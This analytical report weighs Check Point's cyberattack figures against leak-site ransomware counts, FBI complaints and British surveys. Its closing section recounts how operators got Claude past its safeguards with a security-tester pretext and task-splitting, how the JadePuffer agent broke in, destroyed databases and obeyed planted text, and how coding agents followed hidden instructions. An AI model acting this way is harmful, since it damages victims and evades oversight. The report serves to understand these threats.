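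A clearer revision came in 2025. On 11 August, BetaNews' *Ransomware attacks up by 41 percent globally* (2025) reported Check Point's average for July as 1,947. A week later, Check Point Research's *Threat Intelligence News* (2025) gave 2,011 for the same month. Check Point kept the higher number, since it described August's 1,994 as a fall of 1% from July, and 1,994 would have been a rise of 2% from 1,947. The revision added about 3%, and many of the monthly changes that Check Point announces are no larger, including the 3% rise from October to November 2025. A headline about a single month can therefore report a change smaller than a revision.

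The higher July figure may also explain why India has two different averages. The India report gives 2,011 for all industries and a range for education that starts at 4,248. Both numbers exactly match the world averages for July 2025 in *Threat Intelligence News*, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The India report, or the article about it, probably presented worldwide numbers as Indian ones. If so, the top of the education range, 9,817, is India's own figure, and India's average for 2025 is the 3,195 in the global report. There is then no need to assume a second count with different rules.

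These errors and revisions barely affect the 70%. Raising or lowering the 2023 average by 1% would move the result to about 68% or 72%. The quarterly figures in the table also nearly match the published annual averages. They average 1,967 for 2025, against a published 1,968, and 1,150 for 2023, against a published 1,158.

### Earlier records

Check Point's press release of January 2026 has "record levels" in its headline. The record is the highest yearly average in Check Point's own series, and Check Point had announced highs in that series several times before:

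- For the last quarter of 2022, it reported an "all-time high" of 1,168, and it used the same phrase in the headline of its report on the whole year.
- In Check Point Research's *Average Weekly Global Cyberattacks peak with the highest number in 2 years*, the second quarter of 2023 reached 1,258.
- For the third quarter of 2024, it reported another all-time high, 1,876.

The wording for 2023 is odd. If 1,168 was the highest average ever at the end of 2022, then 1,258 was a new record, and Check Point could have said so. Perhaps the researchers looked back only two years. If some earlier quarter was higher than 1,258, Check Point was wrong to call the 2022 figure an all-time high.

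Records are routine in a series that grows over time. In Check Point's revised figures, the average rose every year from 2022 to 2025, so each of those years was a record, including 2023, when the rise was only 1%. The 2022 average was 38% above that of 2021, which puts the 2021 average at about 840 weekly attacks per organization.

A new yearly record was also close to guaranteed by the start of 2025. The average was then about 1,870, well above the 1,673 for all of 2024. Even if attempts had fallen by a tenth and stayed there all year, Check Point could still have announced a record in January 2026.

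### The figures for 2026

The monthly averages for July, August, November and December 2025 were all above the yearly record of 1,968. Comparing a single month with a yearly average makes records look easier to break than they are, so the table compares each month with the same month a year earlier where possible. As before, "about" marks a calculated number.

| Month | Weekly attacks per organization | Change on a year earlier |
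|---|---:|---:|
| July 2025 | 2,011 | about +8% |
| August 2025 | 1,994 | +10% |
| September 2025 | about 1,900 | – |
| October 2025 | 1,938 | +5% |
| November 2025 | 2,003 | +4% |
| December 2025 | 2,027 | +9% |
| January and April 2026, averaged | about 2,160 | – |
| February 2026 | about 2,080 | – |
| March 2026 | 1,995 | −5% |
| May 2026 | 2,055 | – |
| June 2026 | 2,270 | – |
| July 2026 | 2,336 | +16% |
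| August 2026 | 2,422 | about +21% |
| September 2026 | 2,803 | +48% |
| October 2026 | 2,550 | about +32% |

The estimate for January and April relies on Check Point's January-to-July average of 2,150, as reported by GÉANT. If that average covers all organizations, the figures for the two months must add up to seven times 2,150 minus the total for the other five months.

The series seemed to level off in spring 2026. Check Point Research's *March 2026 Cyber Threat Landscape Shows No Relief as Ransomware Rebounds* reports 1,995 weekly attacks per organization for March, 4% below February and 5% below March 2025, and describes "early signs of moderation". The comparison with 2025 needs some caution, because a 5% fall to 1,995 implies about 2,100 for March 2025, yet the first quarter of that year averaged only 1,925. January and February would have had to average about 1,840, which is possible,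 but Check Point may also have revised March 2025 upward after publishing the quarterly figure.

The moderation lasted until May at the latest. The average rose about 10% from May to June, and *Cyber attacks rise 16% as ransomware surges in July* (Tarre, 2026) gives 2,336 for July. September's average of 2,803 was 16% above August's and is the highest monthly figure in the table. October's was 9% lower but still higher than that of any month before September. The average grew 28% between March and October, the fastest sustained rise since the jump of 2024.

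This time the regions did not all move together. Latin America averaged 3,561 in July 2026 and Asia-Pacific 3,316, both well above their averages for the third quarter of 2024. Africa averaged 3,237, down 5% from a year earlier and below its 3,370 in the third quarter of 2024. A new counting rule applied to every customer would tend to raise the figures in all regions, so Africa's fall is modest evidence that the rise up to July came from the attacks themselves or from changes among customers. It doesn't help explain September's much larger increase.

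The 2026 average will almost certainly be another record. The first ten months averaged about 2,280 attacks a week, so November and December would have to average about 400 for the year to fall to 2025's 1,968. If both months match October, the 2026 average will be about 2,330, twice that of 2023 and 18% above that of 2025. That would be the same yearly growth rate Check Point announced in January 2026, but most of the 2025 increase carried over from the jump in 2024, while most of the growth in 2026 took place after May.

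## Whether other measures of cybercrime show the same rise

Other measures of cybercrime moved in different directions between 2023 and 2025. Ransomware gangs named about 50% more victims in 2025 than in 2024, and people reported losing about two-thirds more money to internet crime in 2025 than in 2023. Complaints to the FBI about ransomware and data breaches grew far less than the 70% rise in attacks that Check Point reported. The share of British businesses that noticed an attack fell, as did total ransom payments worldwide.

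### Ransomware victims on leak sites

Anyone who monitors the gangs' leak sites can count the victims named there. That count doesn't depend on who buys Check Point's products or how a gateway logs repeated attacks, so it is a useful check on the weekly average, even when Check Point does the counting.

Check Point's press release says the number of extorted victims grew 53% in 2025, while its blog post says 48%. Quarterly counts can be used to test which is right. The table combines figures from Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2025), its successors *The State of Ransomware* (2026) and *The State of Ransomware Q2 2026* (2026), and Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026), which summarizes the report for the third quarter of 2026. "About" marks an estimate.

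| Quarter | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| January to March | 977 | 2,285 | 2,122 |
| April to June | about 1,250 | 1,607 | 2,139 |
| July to September | 1,270 | 1,592 | 2,830 |
| October to December | about 1,680 | 2,416 | – |
| Whole year | about 5,180 | 7,900 | – |

The estimate for spring 2024 is Check Point Research's average of about 420 victims a month between April and September. The estimate for the end of 2024 is worked backward from later monthly counts and their year-on-year rises. ETN's Finnish article *Suomalaisyrityksiin hyökätään keskimäärin 787 kertaa viikossa* gives 801 victims for October 2025, up 48% in a year. Check Point Research announced 945 for December, up 60%. That leaves 670 for November, when the rise was 22% according to IT Voice's *Check Point Research Reports Increased Global Cyber Attacks* (2025).

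An increase from 5,180 to 7,900 is 53%, which matches the press release. The blog post's 48% would be right if gangs had named about 5,340 victims in 2024, but rounding alone is unlikely to explain the extra 160. Check Point also announced a 48% increase for October 2025 alone, so someone may have copied that monthly figure into the yearly summary, though the match could be a coincidence.

Another security firm, GuidePoint, also found a rise. It counted 7,515 ransomware victims in 2025, up 58%, according to TechNadu's *Ransomware Attacks Surged 58% in 2025, New Report Finds*.

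The number of named victims and Check Point's attack average both climbed during 2024, but they diverged in 2025. Between the last quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025, named victims rose by about 44%, while the average number of attempts Check Point detected per customer organization rose by only 6%.

In the third quarter of 2026, ransomware gangs named 2,830 victims, 78% more than the 1,592 of a year earlier. IT-Online's *Risky GenAI use and ransomware see a rise in cyberattacks* (2026) reported a monthly record of 1,063 in October. From August to September, attempted attacks rose 16% while the number of named victims fell 21%. In October, attempts fell 9% and victims rose 29%. Gangs often wait weeks before naming a victim, so September's attempts could have contributed to October's count, but two months of data can't establish a link.

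### The 50% rise in new groups

Check Point's 50% figure for new ransomware-as-a-service groups compares the number of groups that first appeared each year. It does not mean that 50% more groups were operating, since old groups close while new ones open. Check Point Research counted 45 new groups in the first nine months of 2025. The number of active groups grew from 51 in the first quarter of 2024 to 85 in the third quarter of 2025, fell to 71 in early 2026 and reached 117 by the third quarter of that year.

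Most small groups add little to the victim count. Of the 85 groups active in the third quarter of 2025, 47 named fewer than ten victims each, so together they named at most 423, or 27% of the total.

New groups often consist of experienced criminals. A former affiliate of Qilin founded The Gentlemen after leaving over an unpaid commission of about $48,000. The group began posting victims in September 2025 and was competing for first place a year later. Researchers at Nord Security, a maker of privacy and security software, found that the founder lured former colleagues by offering them 90% of the proceeds instead of the usual 70 to 80%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (2026). The count of new groups therefore rose by one when existing criminals moved from one group to another.

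The security company NCC Group gives the same warning about the newcomers of 2026. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Surge 23% in October Following Record Quarter* (2026), its researchers recommend calling them "newly observed brands rather than entirely new threat actors". Forty-two such brands named their first victims in the third quarter of 2026, nearly as many as in the first nine months of 2025. Brands have evidently become easy to start, but their number is a poor guide to how many people are breaking into companies.

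### Who is missing from leak sites, and who is on them by mistake

Check Point (2026) describes leak-site data as "inherently biased" in a note to its March figures. The largest missing group is probably victims who pay quickly, because a gang that has been paid has less reason to publish their names. @IT's *ランサムウェア被害は減るどころか過去最多 不正アクセスが相次ぐ影で1063件を記録* (2026) similarly cautions that the October record of 1,063 counts only organizations that gangs chose to name and excludes attacks that nobody publicized.

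This gap can make the count rise without any extra attacks. Suppose gangs attack 1,000 organizations and name all the victims that refuse to pay and no others. If 40% pay, 600 names appear. If the payment rate then falls to 25%, the same number of attacks produces 750 names, a 25% increase. Check Point Research gave a range of 25 to 40% for the payment rate in 2025.

The payment rate fell from 85% in 2019 to about 23% in 2026, according to Check Point Research. Under the same simple assumptions, that alone would multiply the number of names by five, so growth in leak-site victims over many years is weak evidence of growth in attacks. The 78% rise between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026 is stronger evidence, because even a drop in the payment rate from 40% to 23% over that period would have increased the number of names by only 28%.

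Some victims are missing for other reasons. In September 2025, Check Point Research identified more than 15 organizations that the revived gang LockBit had attacked but not listed. LockBit typically gave victims 30 days before publishing their data. Qilin briefly listed an Israeli hospital, Shamir Medical Center, then withdrew the listing because being associated with politically motivated attacks might bring the gang trouble.

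Other errors push the count up. LockBit named 163 victims in the first quarter of 2026, but Check Point Research added the caveat that this assumes the claims are genuine and not "recycled or fictional". A gang rebuilding its reputation has a reason to appear active, since affiliates prefer successful gangs. DragonForce, which also recruits affiliates, announced a coalition with Qilin and LockBit, but researchers found no evidence of joint operations. In July 2026 a group called DeadLock listed most of its victims in one batch. These were apparently older cases, but they add to the total for the month in which they were published.

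Paying a ransom does not always keep a name off a gang's list of victims, and one break-in can add several names. Infosecurity Magazine's *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (2026) reports that the South African technology company MIP Holdings paid The Gentlemen after an attack in June 2026, and that the gang later began listing MIP's clients to extort them too. The article also cites the research firm Comparitech, which counted 2,627 claimed attacks in the third quarter of 2026, of which victims had confirmed only 247, or 9%. The other 91% are not necessarily false, because few companies voluntarily disclose attacks, but outsiders have only the gangs' claims as evidence.

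A single campaign can also distort a comparison. In December 2024, the gang Cl0p attacked many organizations through a flaw in Cleo's file-transfer software, and early in 2025 it named about 390 of them. As a result, the number of victims named in the first quarter of 2026 appeared to be down 7% from a year earlier, but Check Point Research found a 5% rise when it excluded Cl0p from both periods. Removing those 390 names from the 2025 total would lower that year's growth from 53% to about 45%.

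Counters who watch the same sites still reach different results:

| Who counted | Claimed attacks, July to September 2026 | Change on the previous quarter | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Check Point | 2,830 | +32% | +78% |
| Comparitech | 2,627 | +27% | +61% |
| Nord Security | 2,894 | +9% | +50% |

The totals are within about 10% of each other, but the growth rates differ much more, because Nord Security counted far more attacks in the earlier periods. Companies monitor different sets of sites and probably treat duplicates and late postings differently. They also revise their figures. Check Point Research (2026) first reported 678 victims for January 2026 and later raised that to 732, an increase of 8%. The direction is still clear, because all three companies found growth of at least 50% in a year.

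### What victims paid

Traceable ransom payments fell by about a third from 2023 to 2025, while Check Point's attack average rose 70%. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, put the 2023 total at $1.25 billion. Check Point Research put the 2025 total at more than $820 million. The final difference may be smaller, because analysts keep finding wallets that belonged to gangs and adding those payments to past totals.

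The share of victims who pay has fallen too, although estimates vary. Chainalysis estimates that 28% paid in 2025, the lowest rate it has recorded. Coveware, a firm that negotiates with gangs on victims' behalf, reports that fewer than one in four cases now ends in payment. In *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), the security company Sophos reports a much higher share, 48%, which is close to the average of the previous four years.

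Most of that disagreement arises because the two figures cover different groups. Sophos' 48% covers only organizations whose data the attackers encrypted, which happened in 56% of attacks. If nobody else paid, the payment rate for all attacks would be 0.56 × 0.48, or 27%, almost the same as Chainalysis' figure. Some organizations whose data was stolen but not encrypted probably paid too, so the overall rate in the Sophos survey may be somewhat higher.

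Averages are unreliable here as well. The average ransom payment reported by Coveware fell 45% in one quarter of 2026, to just over $1 million, while the median rose 167%, to $400,000. That can happen when very large payments become rarer and typical ones grow.

A victim that refuses to pay still has to restore its systems and deal with the theft. Sophos found that recovery cost an average of $1.7 million per incident, up 11% in a year. Lower payments suggest that a gang now earns less for each victim it names, which gives it a reason to attack more of them.

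### Complaints to the FBI

People and companies in the United States can report internet crime to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). Its yearly totals cover whatever victims choose to report, from romance scams to attacks on hospitals. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) records 1,008,597 complaints for 2025. That is 17% more than the 859,000 in 2024, according to CU Times' *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (2026).

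Reported losses grew much faster, from $12.5 billion in 2023 to $16.6 billion in 2024 and nearly $21 billion in 2025. This two-year increase of about two-thirds is close to Check Point's 70%, but probably by coincidence. The largest category, at $8.6 billion, is investment fraud, in which criminals persuade people to put money into something worthless, and firewalls detect little of it. Losses also rose by about a fifth in 2023, when Check Point's average was almost flat.

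Complaints about the crimes that Check Point's products are meant to stop grew more slowly. The Record (2026) reported that the center received 3,611 ransomware complaints in 2025, up 14% from 3,156 in 2024. The FBI (2025) reported a 9% rise in 2024, which implies roughly 2,900 complaints in 2023 and an increase of about a quarter over two years. Data-breach complaints fell from 3,727 in 2023 to 3,204 in 2024, then rose to nearly 4,000 in 2025, about 7% above the 2023 total.

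These numbers are incomplete because most ransomware victims never file a complaint. The loss figures are even less complete. Victims reported $32.3 million in ransomware losses for 2025, and Security Point Break (2026) cites the FBI's explanation that many leave out downtime, repairs and lost business. One large company's recovery could cost more than that national total. The complaint counts can still show trends if the share of victims who report stays about the same, and they don't suggest growth of 70%.

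### British businesses and the most serious incidents

A survey can reach victims who would never contact the police. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and its Home Office commission an annual survey of a representative sample of organizations, including many that are not customers of any security company. In their *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), 43% of businesses reported a breach or attack in the previous 12 months, the same share as a year earlier and down from 50% in the 2023/2024 survey.

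Interviewers collected the newest answers between August and December 2025, so they cover much of the period in which Check Point's average for the United Kingdom rose 23%. The two results are compatible because interviewers asked whether a business had noticed any attack, and a firm that went from ten phishing emails to a thousand would answer "yes" both times. Some businesses interviewed in depth said that phishing had become easier to commit and more frequent. But more attempts per business should also lead some businesses to notice an attack for the first time, and the survey found no sign of that.

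The share of businesses reporting ransomware fell to 1%, from 3% in each of the two earlier surveys. The survey's figures imply a population of about 1.4 million businesses, so 1% would be around 14,000, or anywhere from 7,000 to 21,000 given rounding. Leak sites named about 7,900 victims worldwide in 2025. Even if some respondents were reporting failed attacks, gangs evidently publish only a small share of their attacks.

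Insurers' claims records are similarly incomplete. In the British survey, 47% of businesses had some insurance against cyber risks, and the median cost of a firm's most disruptive breach or attack was £0. Most incidents would therefore never lead to a claim, but expensive ones should appear more reliably in insurers' data than in a survey.

Serious cyber incidents in Britain more than tripled in two years, while the survey's share of affected businesses fell. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government agency that helps organizations through major attacks, classed 62 incidents as nationally significant in the year to August 2023, 89 in the next year and 204 in the year to August 2025. The total number of incidents its specialists handled rose from 371 to 430, then hardly changed, at 429 in the last year. The agency could have become readier to call an incident significant, but it's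 also plausible that attackers did more damage to large organizations while affecting about the same number of small firms. A survey of mostly small firms would barely show that change.

### How attempts and breaches come apart

The number of breaches equals the number of attempts multiplied by the share that succeed. If attempts rise 70% and breaches stay level, the success rate must have fallen by 41%. Automation makes such a fall likely, because when another thousand attempts cost a criminal almost nothing, it is worth trying targets that will block nearly all of them.

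Better defenses have the same effect. The share of British information and communication businesses that noticed a breach or attack was 69% in one survey and 63% in the next, which the survey's statisticians treat as no change. But the share that became victims of a cybercrime fell by about half, from 43% to 22%.

Breaches can also rise without a rise in attempts. Cl0p reached about 390 victims through one flaw in Cleo's software. The Gentlemen, another gang, named 38 victims in its first month. It had a stock of about 14,700 network devices that attackers had already broken into, probably before the gang launched. Any detectable attempts against those devices happened earlier, and the gang could choose when to use that access to attack victims.

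Between the 2024 and 2025 editions of Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual study that pools cases from many investigators, the number of incidents fell 28%, from 30,458 to 22,052. The number of those incidents that were confirmed breaches rose 15%, from 10,626 to 12,195. Different organizations contribute cases each year, so part of both changes may come from the sample. The 2025 edition's cases end in October 2024, too early to test Check Point's figure for 2025.

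### What researchers have criticized

Scholars have long distrusted cybercrime statistics. Microsoft researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley explained one reason in *Sex, Lies and Cybercrime Surveys* (2011). Most people lose nothing to cybercrime and a few lose a great deal, so a handful of answers can determine a national estimate. If one person in a survey of 1,000 claims to have lost $50,000, that answer adds $50 to the average loss and $10 billion to an estimate for 200 million adults. Exaggerations don't cancel out, because nobody can report a loss below zero.

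The British survey has the same lopsided pattern. Businesses that were victims of cybercrime had a median of three crimes in a year but a mean of 19. The official estimate of 5.19 million crimes uses the mean, as a total has to, so it depends heavily on a few respondents who reported very many crimes. The statisticians recognize the problem for costs, where they emphasize medians and warn that rare, expensive incidents are hard to measure in a survey of this size.

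The Consumer Federation of America estimated that Americans lost $148.2 billion to online crime in 2025, up 25.8%, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The estimate is about 7.1 times the losses reported to the FBI. The ratio is also 7.1 for cryptocurrency losses, so the federation seems to have applied one multiplier throughout. If so, its growth rate repeats the growth in the FBI's figures and doesn't independently confirm it. The multiplier may be reasonable, since many victims never report, but any error in it would carry over to the total.

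Benjamin Edwards, Steven Hofmeyr and Stephanie Forrest tested whether data breaches were getting worse in *Hype and Heavy Tails* (2015). They fitted statistical models to a decade of publicly reported American breaches and found that neither their size nor their frequency had increased. Breach sizes vary so widely that a record-breaking case will occasionally occur even when nothing has changed. Their data is too old to settle what happened after 2023, but anyone explaining a rise should still check first whether ordinary variation could have produced it. Chance probably doesn't explain Check Point's 70% rise, because the figure is an average over a very large number of events, but more data would not remove the effect of a change in the sample or counting method.

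In *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019), Ross Anderson and colleagues found that payment fraud had grown in value since their first study in 2012 but had fallen slightly as a share of all payments, because people were paying for much more online. Check Point also accounts for scale by dividing by the number of organizations, which is better than reporting a raw total. But if each organization keeps adding cloud services, devices and AI tools, attempts per organization can rise even if attempts per system do not.

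The table compares the measures. For the British survey, each year is the one in which most of the interviews took place. The National Cyber Security Centre's years end in August, and Verizon's end in October.

| Measure | Who counts | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2023 to 2025 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Weekly attack attempts per organization | Check Point | 1,158 | 1,673 | 1,968 | +70% |
| Victims named on leak sites | Check Point Research | – | about 5,180 | 7,900 | +53% (from 2024) |
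| Victims named on leak sites | GuidePoint | – | about 4,760 | 7,515 | +58% (from 2024) |
| Traceable ransom payments | Blockchain analysts | $1.25 billion | – | over $820 million | about −34% |
| Losses from all internet crime | FBI | $12.5 billion | $16.6 billion | nearly $21 billion | about +67% |
| Ransomware complaints | FBI | about 2,900 | 3,156 | 3,611 | about +25% |
| Data-breach complaints | FBI | 3,727 | 3,204 | nearly 4,000 | about +7% |
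| British businesses noticing a breach or attack | DSIT and Home Office | 50% | 43% | 43% | −7 points |
| British businesses reporting ransomware | DSIT and Home Office | 3% | 3% | 1% | −2 points |
| Nationally significant incidents in Britain | National Cyber Security Centre | 62 | 89 | 204 | +229% |
| Confirmed breaches in pooled cases | Verizon | 10,626 | 12,195 | – | +15% (to 2024) |

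## What "AI-driven" can mean

A headline about "AI-driven attacks" can refer to software with no AI in it, criminals who use a chatbot for part of their work, an AI system that carries out most of a break-in by itself, or an attack on a company's own AI tools. Check Point wrote about all four in its 2026 report.

### Four meanings

Automation is by far the oldest of the things "AI-driven" can refer to. A program that tries stolen passwords on thousands of login pages only follows fixed instructions. WannaCry and NotPetya, which caused damage worldwide in 2017, spread from computer to computer without anyone directing them, and neither used AI. Check Point's *Global Cyber Attacks Remain Near Record Highs in February 2026* (2026) lists automation first among the reasons for the continuing rise in attacks.

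In an AI-assisted attack, people use AI for some of the work and decide what to do with the result. The ransomware gang The Gentlemen is a well-documented example because its internal chats leaked. InfoCom's *Η AI ανοίγει τον δρόμο στο κυβερνοέγκλημα και το ransomware εξελίσσεται* (2026) reports that Check Point Research learned from the chats that the gang's administrator had built its management system in about three days with help from the AI models DeepSeek and Qwen. The researchers did not find AI carrying out attacks by itself. IT-Branschen's *AI and cartels drive new ransomware threats* (2025) reports that another gang, Global Group, sold "AI-powered negotiation assistance" that adapts the pressure on a victim to get a larger ransom. Neither use would appear in a firewall's log, since the first happens on the gang's own computers and the second happens after the break-in.

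In an autonomous attack, an AI system chooses and carries out most of the steps. It can adapt to unexpected events, for example by reading an error message and trying another approach. A person may still pick the victim or approve important decisions, so the line between assistance and autonomy isn't sharp.

ITPro's *No honor amongst thieves, as hacker betrays his own gang* describes a criminal close to that line. Azazel, an affiliate of The Gentlemen, attacked more than two dozen organizations in six countries. The security company CloudSEK found that he ran his attacks through an AI agent, a language model that can operate other software, and had given it remote access to victims' systems. CloudSEK's findings, as ITPro reports them, don't show how many of the steps the agent chose.

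Some attacks target AI systems, whether or not the attacker uses AI. In a weekly bulletin from July 2026, Check Point Research (2026) described a demonstration in which researchers hid malicious instructions in open-source project files, and coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI carried them out. Criminals also attack AI software.

The table sorts statements from Check Point's press release and from the summary by Check Point Research.

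| Check Point's statement | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Attackers "increasingly leverage automation and AI" | Automation and AI-assisted attacks, in unknown proportions |
| AI makes familiar techniques faster | AI-assisted attacks |
| There are "early signs" of autonomous techniques | Autonomous attacks |
| 40% of the MCP servers examined had weaknesses | Openings for attacks on AI systems |
| Risky prompts increased by 97% in 2025 | Employees' use of AI, which is not an attack |

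Most of Check Point's evidence about attackers is about AI helping with work that people already did without it, such as developing malicious software. Finkelstein's phrase "early signs" is the only cautious wording about autonomy, and it was easy to leave out. TechIntelPro's *Check Point 2026 Report* (2026) lists "autonomous techniques" among the things AI is already enabling, along with faster scouting and personalized deception.

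Check Point was still mentioning AI alongside automation in November 2026, when Ian van Rensburg, its head of security engineering in Africa, told IT-Online that criminals were "using automation and AI" to attack at an unprecedented scale.

### The espionage campaign that used Claude

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, detected a spying operation in mid-September 2025 and made it public in November. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The operators targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

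Human operators chose the targets and got around Claude's training against harmful requests by claiming to work for security firms that were testing defenses. Their software split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless one at a time. Claude then mapped the targets' systems, found weaknesses, wrote and tested code to exploit them, tried stolen credentials and sorted the stolen data by its value to a spy. The operators approved the move from scouting to breaking in, the use of the credentials and the final choice of data to take.

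Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort. Its two worked examples suggest that people contributed an even smaller share of the time. In one, an operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing one to four hours of Claude's work. In the other, the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing two to six hours of work. If the shorter reviews were for the shorter jobs, the operator spent only about 3 to 6% as much time as Claude. Any such percentage depends on how much weight one gives a decision to break into a government agency compared with an hour of scanning.

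The campaign fits the definition of an autonomous attack, although people kept control of the main decisions. They also had to check the results, because Claude often overstated what it had found, reporting credentials that didn't work or presenting public information as an important discovery. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to attacks without human involvement.

Anthropic could reconstruct all this because the operators used accounts on its service. At the peak, they sent thousands of requests, several per second, much faster than a person could type. Anthropic had no comparable data on attackers who used other companies' models, so its suggestion that the case "likely reflects consistent patterns" across the leading models is an extrapolation. Its report omits the logs that other investigators would need to check the 80 to 90% figure.

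### JadePuffer

*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), which the cloud security company Sysdig published on 1 July 2026, describes the case that comes closest to an attack without people. Sysdig considers it the first documented ransomware operation that a language model ran from start to finish. JadePuffer is Sysdig's name for the unknown operator.

The agent used a known flaw to break into a server running Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It searched that server for passwords and keys, then attacked a separate production database server. It encrypted 1,342 configuration records there, deleted the originals, left a ransom note, and then deleted whole databases. It displayed the encryption key once and never saved it, so the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying.

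Sysdig captured more than 600 pieces of the attacker's code. Many contained comments explaining the purpose of a step, such as why a database was worth deleting. People rarely write such comments in commands they will use once. When a login to a newly created account failed, the agent worked out the cause and sent a 15-line correction 31 seconds later. It also acted on ordinary prose that someone had planted on the target, which a program that only searches for patterns would not have interpreted.

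The comments are weaker evidence than the quick corrections, because a person could have asked a chatbot for the code and then run it. Each correction dealt with the error that had just occurred, and a person would have needed longer to read the message, find the cause and write the fix.

It is less certain that the model ran everything. Someone set up the agent, and Clark could not see its instructions. The agent logged in to the database server with an administrator's credentials of unknown origin, so a person may have supplied both the credentials and the target. ITPro's *It's a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading* said that the operation "still needed a human in the loop".

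There may have been only one real victim. Clark mentions planted text and a file that the agent saved "inside the jail", which suggests that the Langflow server was a decoy for observing attackers.

The payment address in the ransom note may be a sign that the model invented details. It is the standard example in Bitcoin's developer documentation and appears many times in language models' training data. The address also belongs to an active wallet. Clark could not tell whether the model copied the address, in which case any ransom would have gone to a stranger, or the operator happens to control the wallet.

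In its July bulletin, Check Point Research said JadePuffer was autonomous and operated "without direct human control". It also reported that the operation had copied information out of the database before deleting it. Clark had found no proof of this, only the agent's own comment that it had backed up the data. Within two weeks, Check Point had reported that unverified comment as fact.

Later that month the operator returned to the same Langflow server with new ransomware. It targets about 180 file types, including AI models and their training data, according to Help Net Security's *JadePuffer returns with ransomware built to target AI models and infrastructure* (2026). The second operation was both an autonomous attack and an attack on an AI system, so calling it "AI-driven" could mean either.

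### n0n

The extortion group n0n claims far more victims than the other two cases combined, but the evidence that AI runs its attacks is much weaker. Infosecurity Magazine's *Emerging Ransomware Gang Uses Backup Destruction Threats* reported that researchers first noticed the group on 18 September 2026. According to Check Point's figures in Ta Nea's *Αυξημένες κατά 26% οι κυβερνοεπιθέσεις στην Ελλάδα* (2026), n0n accounted for 2% of victims named on leak sites in September and 8% in October, which placed it third behind The Gentlemen and Qilin.

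Eight percent of October's 1,063 victims is about 85. NCC Group counted 133 n0n victims that month and ranked n0n second, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Part of the gap may come from n0n's unusual way of listing victims. IntelFusions' *Extortion crew N0n unmasks unpaid victims after three days* (2026) found 64 listings since 5 October with placeholders such as "Company #95" and little more than an industry and a location. IntelFusions could match seven of them to names that n0n published later, six after exactly three days. A tally that includes the placeholders will be higher, and it will count a victim twice if it also includes the later name.

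The ransomware group n0n became the most active in November, with 124 named victims and 180 claims in all, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Hit Record Monthly High in November* (2026). Marchive (2026) reported in *Ransomware : n0n, cette nouvelle enseigne prolifique à qui très peu disent oui* that the group had made about 340 claims between its first appearance and 2 December.

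All of these are the criminals' own claims. Of the 1,122 attacks that all groups claimed in November, victims had confirmed 74 by early December. n0n's break-ins were also less impressive than the best-known names on its list suggest. According to TechRadar's *Mastercard and Visa data leaked in breach*, JPMorgan Chase, Visa and Mastercard traced the incidents to outside service providers. JPMorgan Chase and Mastercard described the exposed data as marketing and contact information, and Visa said no payment data was affected.

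@IT (2026) reported that Check Point describes n0n as an active user of commercial generative AI platforms and treats its rapid rise as an example of AI making attackers more efficient. The most specific evidence comes from the security company SOCRadar, which found signs that n0n had used AI coding agents to develop and maintain its attack tools. Another firm, ZeroFox, rated the group's technical skill as low to medium. The researchers who first described n0n found that it got into networks with passwords that other criminals' software had stolen, which requires no AI.

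On that evidence, n0n's attacks are AI-assisted. SOCRadar's findings are about how the group made its tools, so they don't show whether a person or an agent ran each break-in. National Law Review's *Ransomware Group n0n Claims it Hit Financial Industry with AI Agents* went further and said the group "uses independent AI agents to attack its victims".

Rebecca Moody, head of data research at Comparitech, thinks n0n's quick rise shows how AI lets groups expand their operations. AI could well have helped, since a small group that can produce tools quickly has more time to attack victims. But experienced criminals with a large supply of stolen passwords could fill a leak site within weeks without AI, so the number of victims is poor evidence of AI use.

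### Why a blocked attempt rarely reveals AI

A scan produces much the same traffic at a firewall whether a person, a simple program or an AI agent started it. The operators of the Claude campaign relied mostly on open-source tools that security testers also use, such as network scanners and password crackers, so a product that blocked one of their scans would have logged it as an ordinary scan.

Blocking an attempt also limits the evidence of whether AI was behind it. Sysdig identified JadePuffer as a language model's work from code it received after the agent had entered the first server. If a gateway had stopped the first request, Sysdig would not have seen the agent correct its mistakes. Speed alone is weak evidence of AI, because simple programs are fast too. It becomes stronger evidence when each step responds sensibly to the result of the last one, and an investigator needs the whole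 sequence to see this pattern.

It is similarly hard to tell whether AI was used in phishing, since a well-written email may come from a chatbot or a person. Check Point itself concedes in its Iberian edition that AI's part in an attack is rarely visible.

Investigators have had more success with other traces:

| Trace | Where it revealed AI | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| An AI provider's account logs | The Claude campaign | Use of other providers' models, or of models on the attackers' own computers |
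| Code captured during an attack | JadePuffer | The instructions a person gave the agent |
| Tools recovered from attackers | n0n | Who or what carried out each attack |
| Leaked conversations | The Gentlemen | Anything the members did not discuss |
| Prompts left in a program | PromptLock | Who wrote the program, and why |

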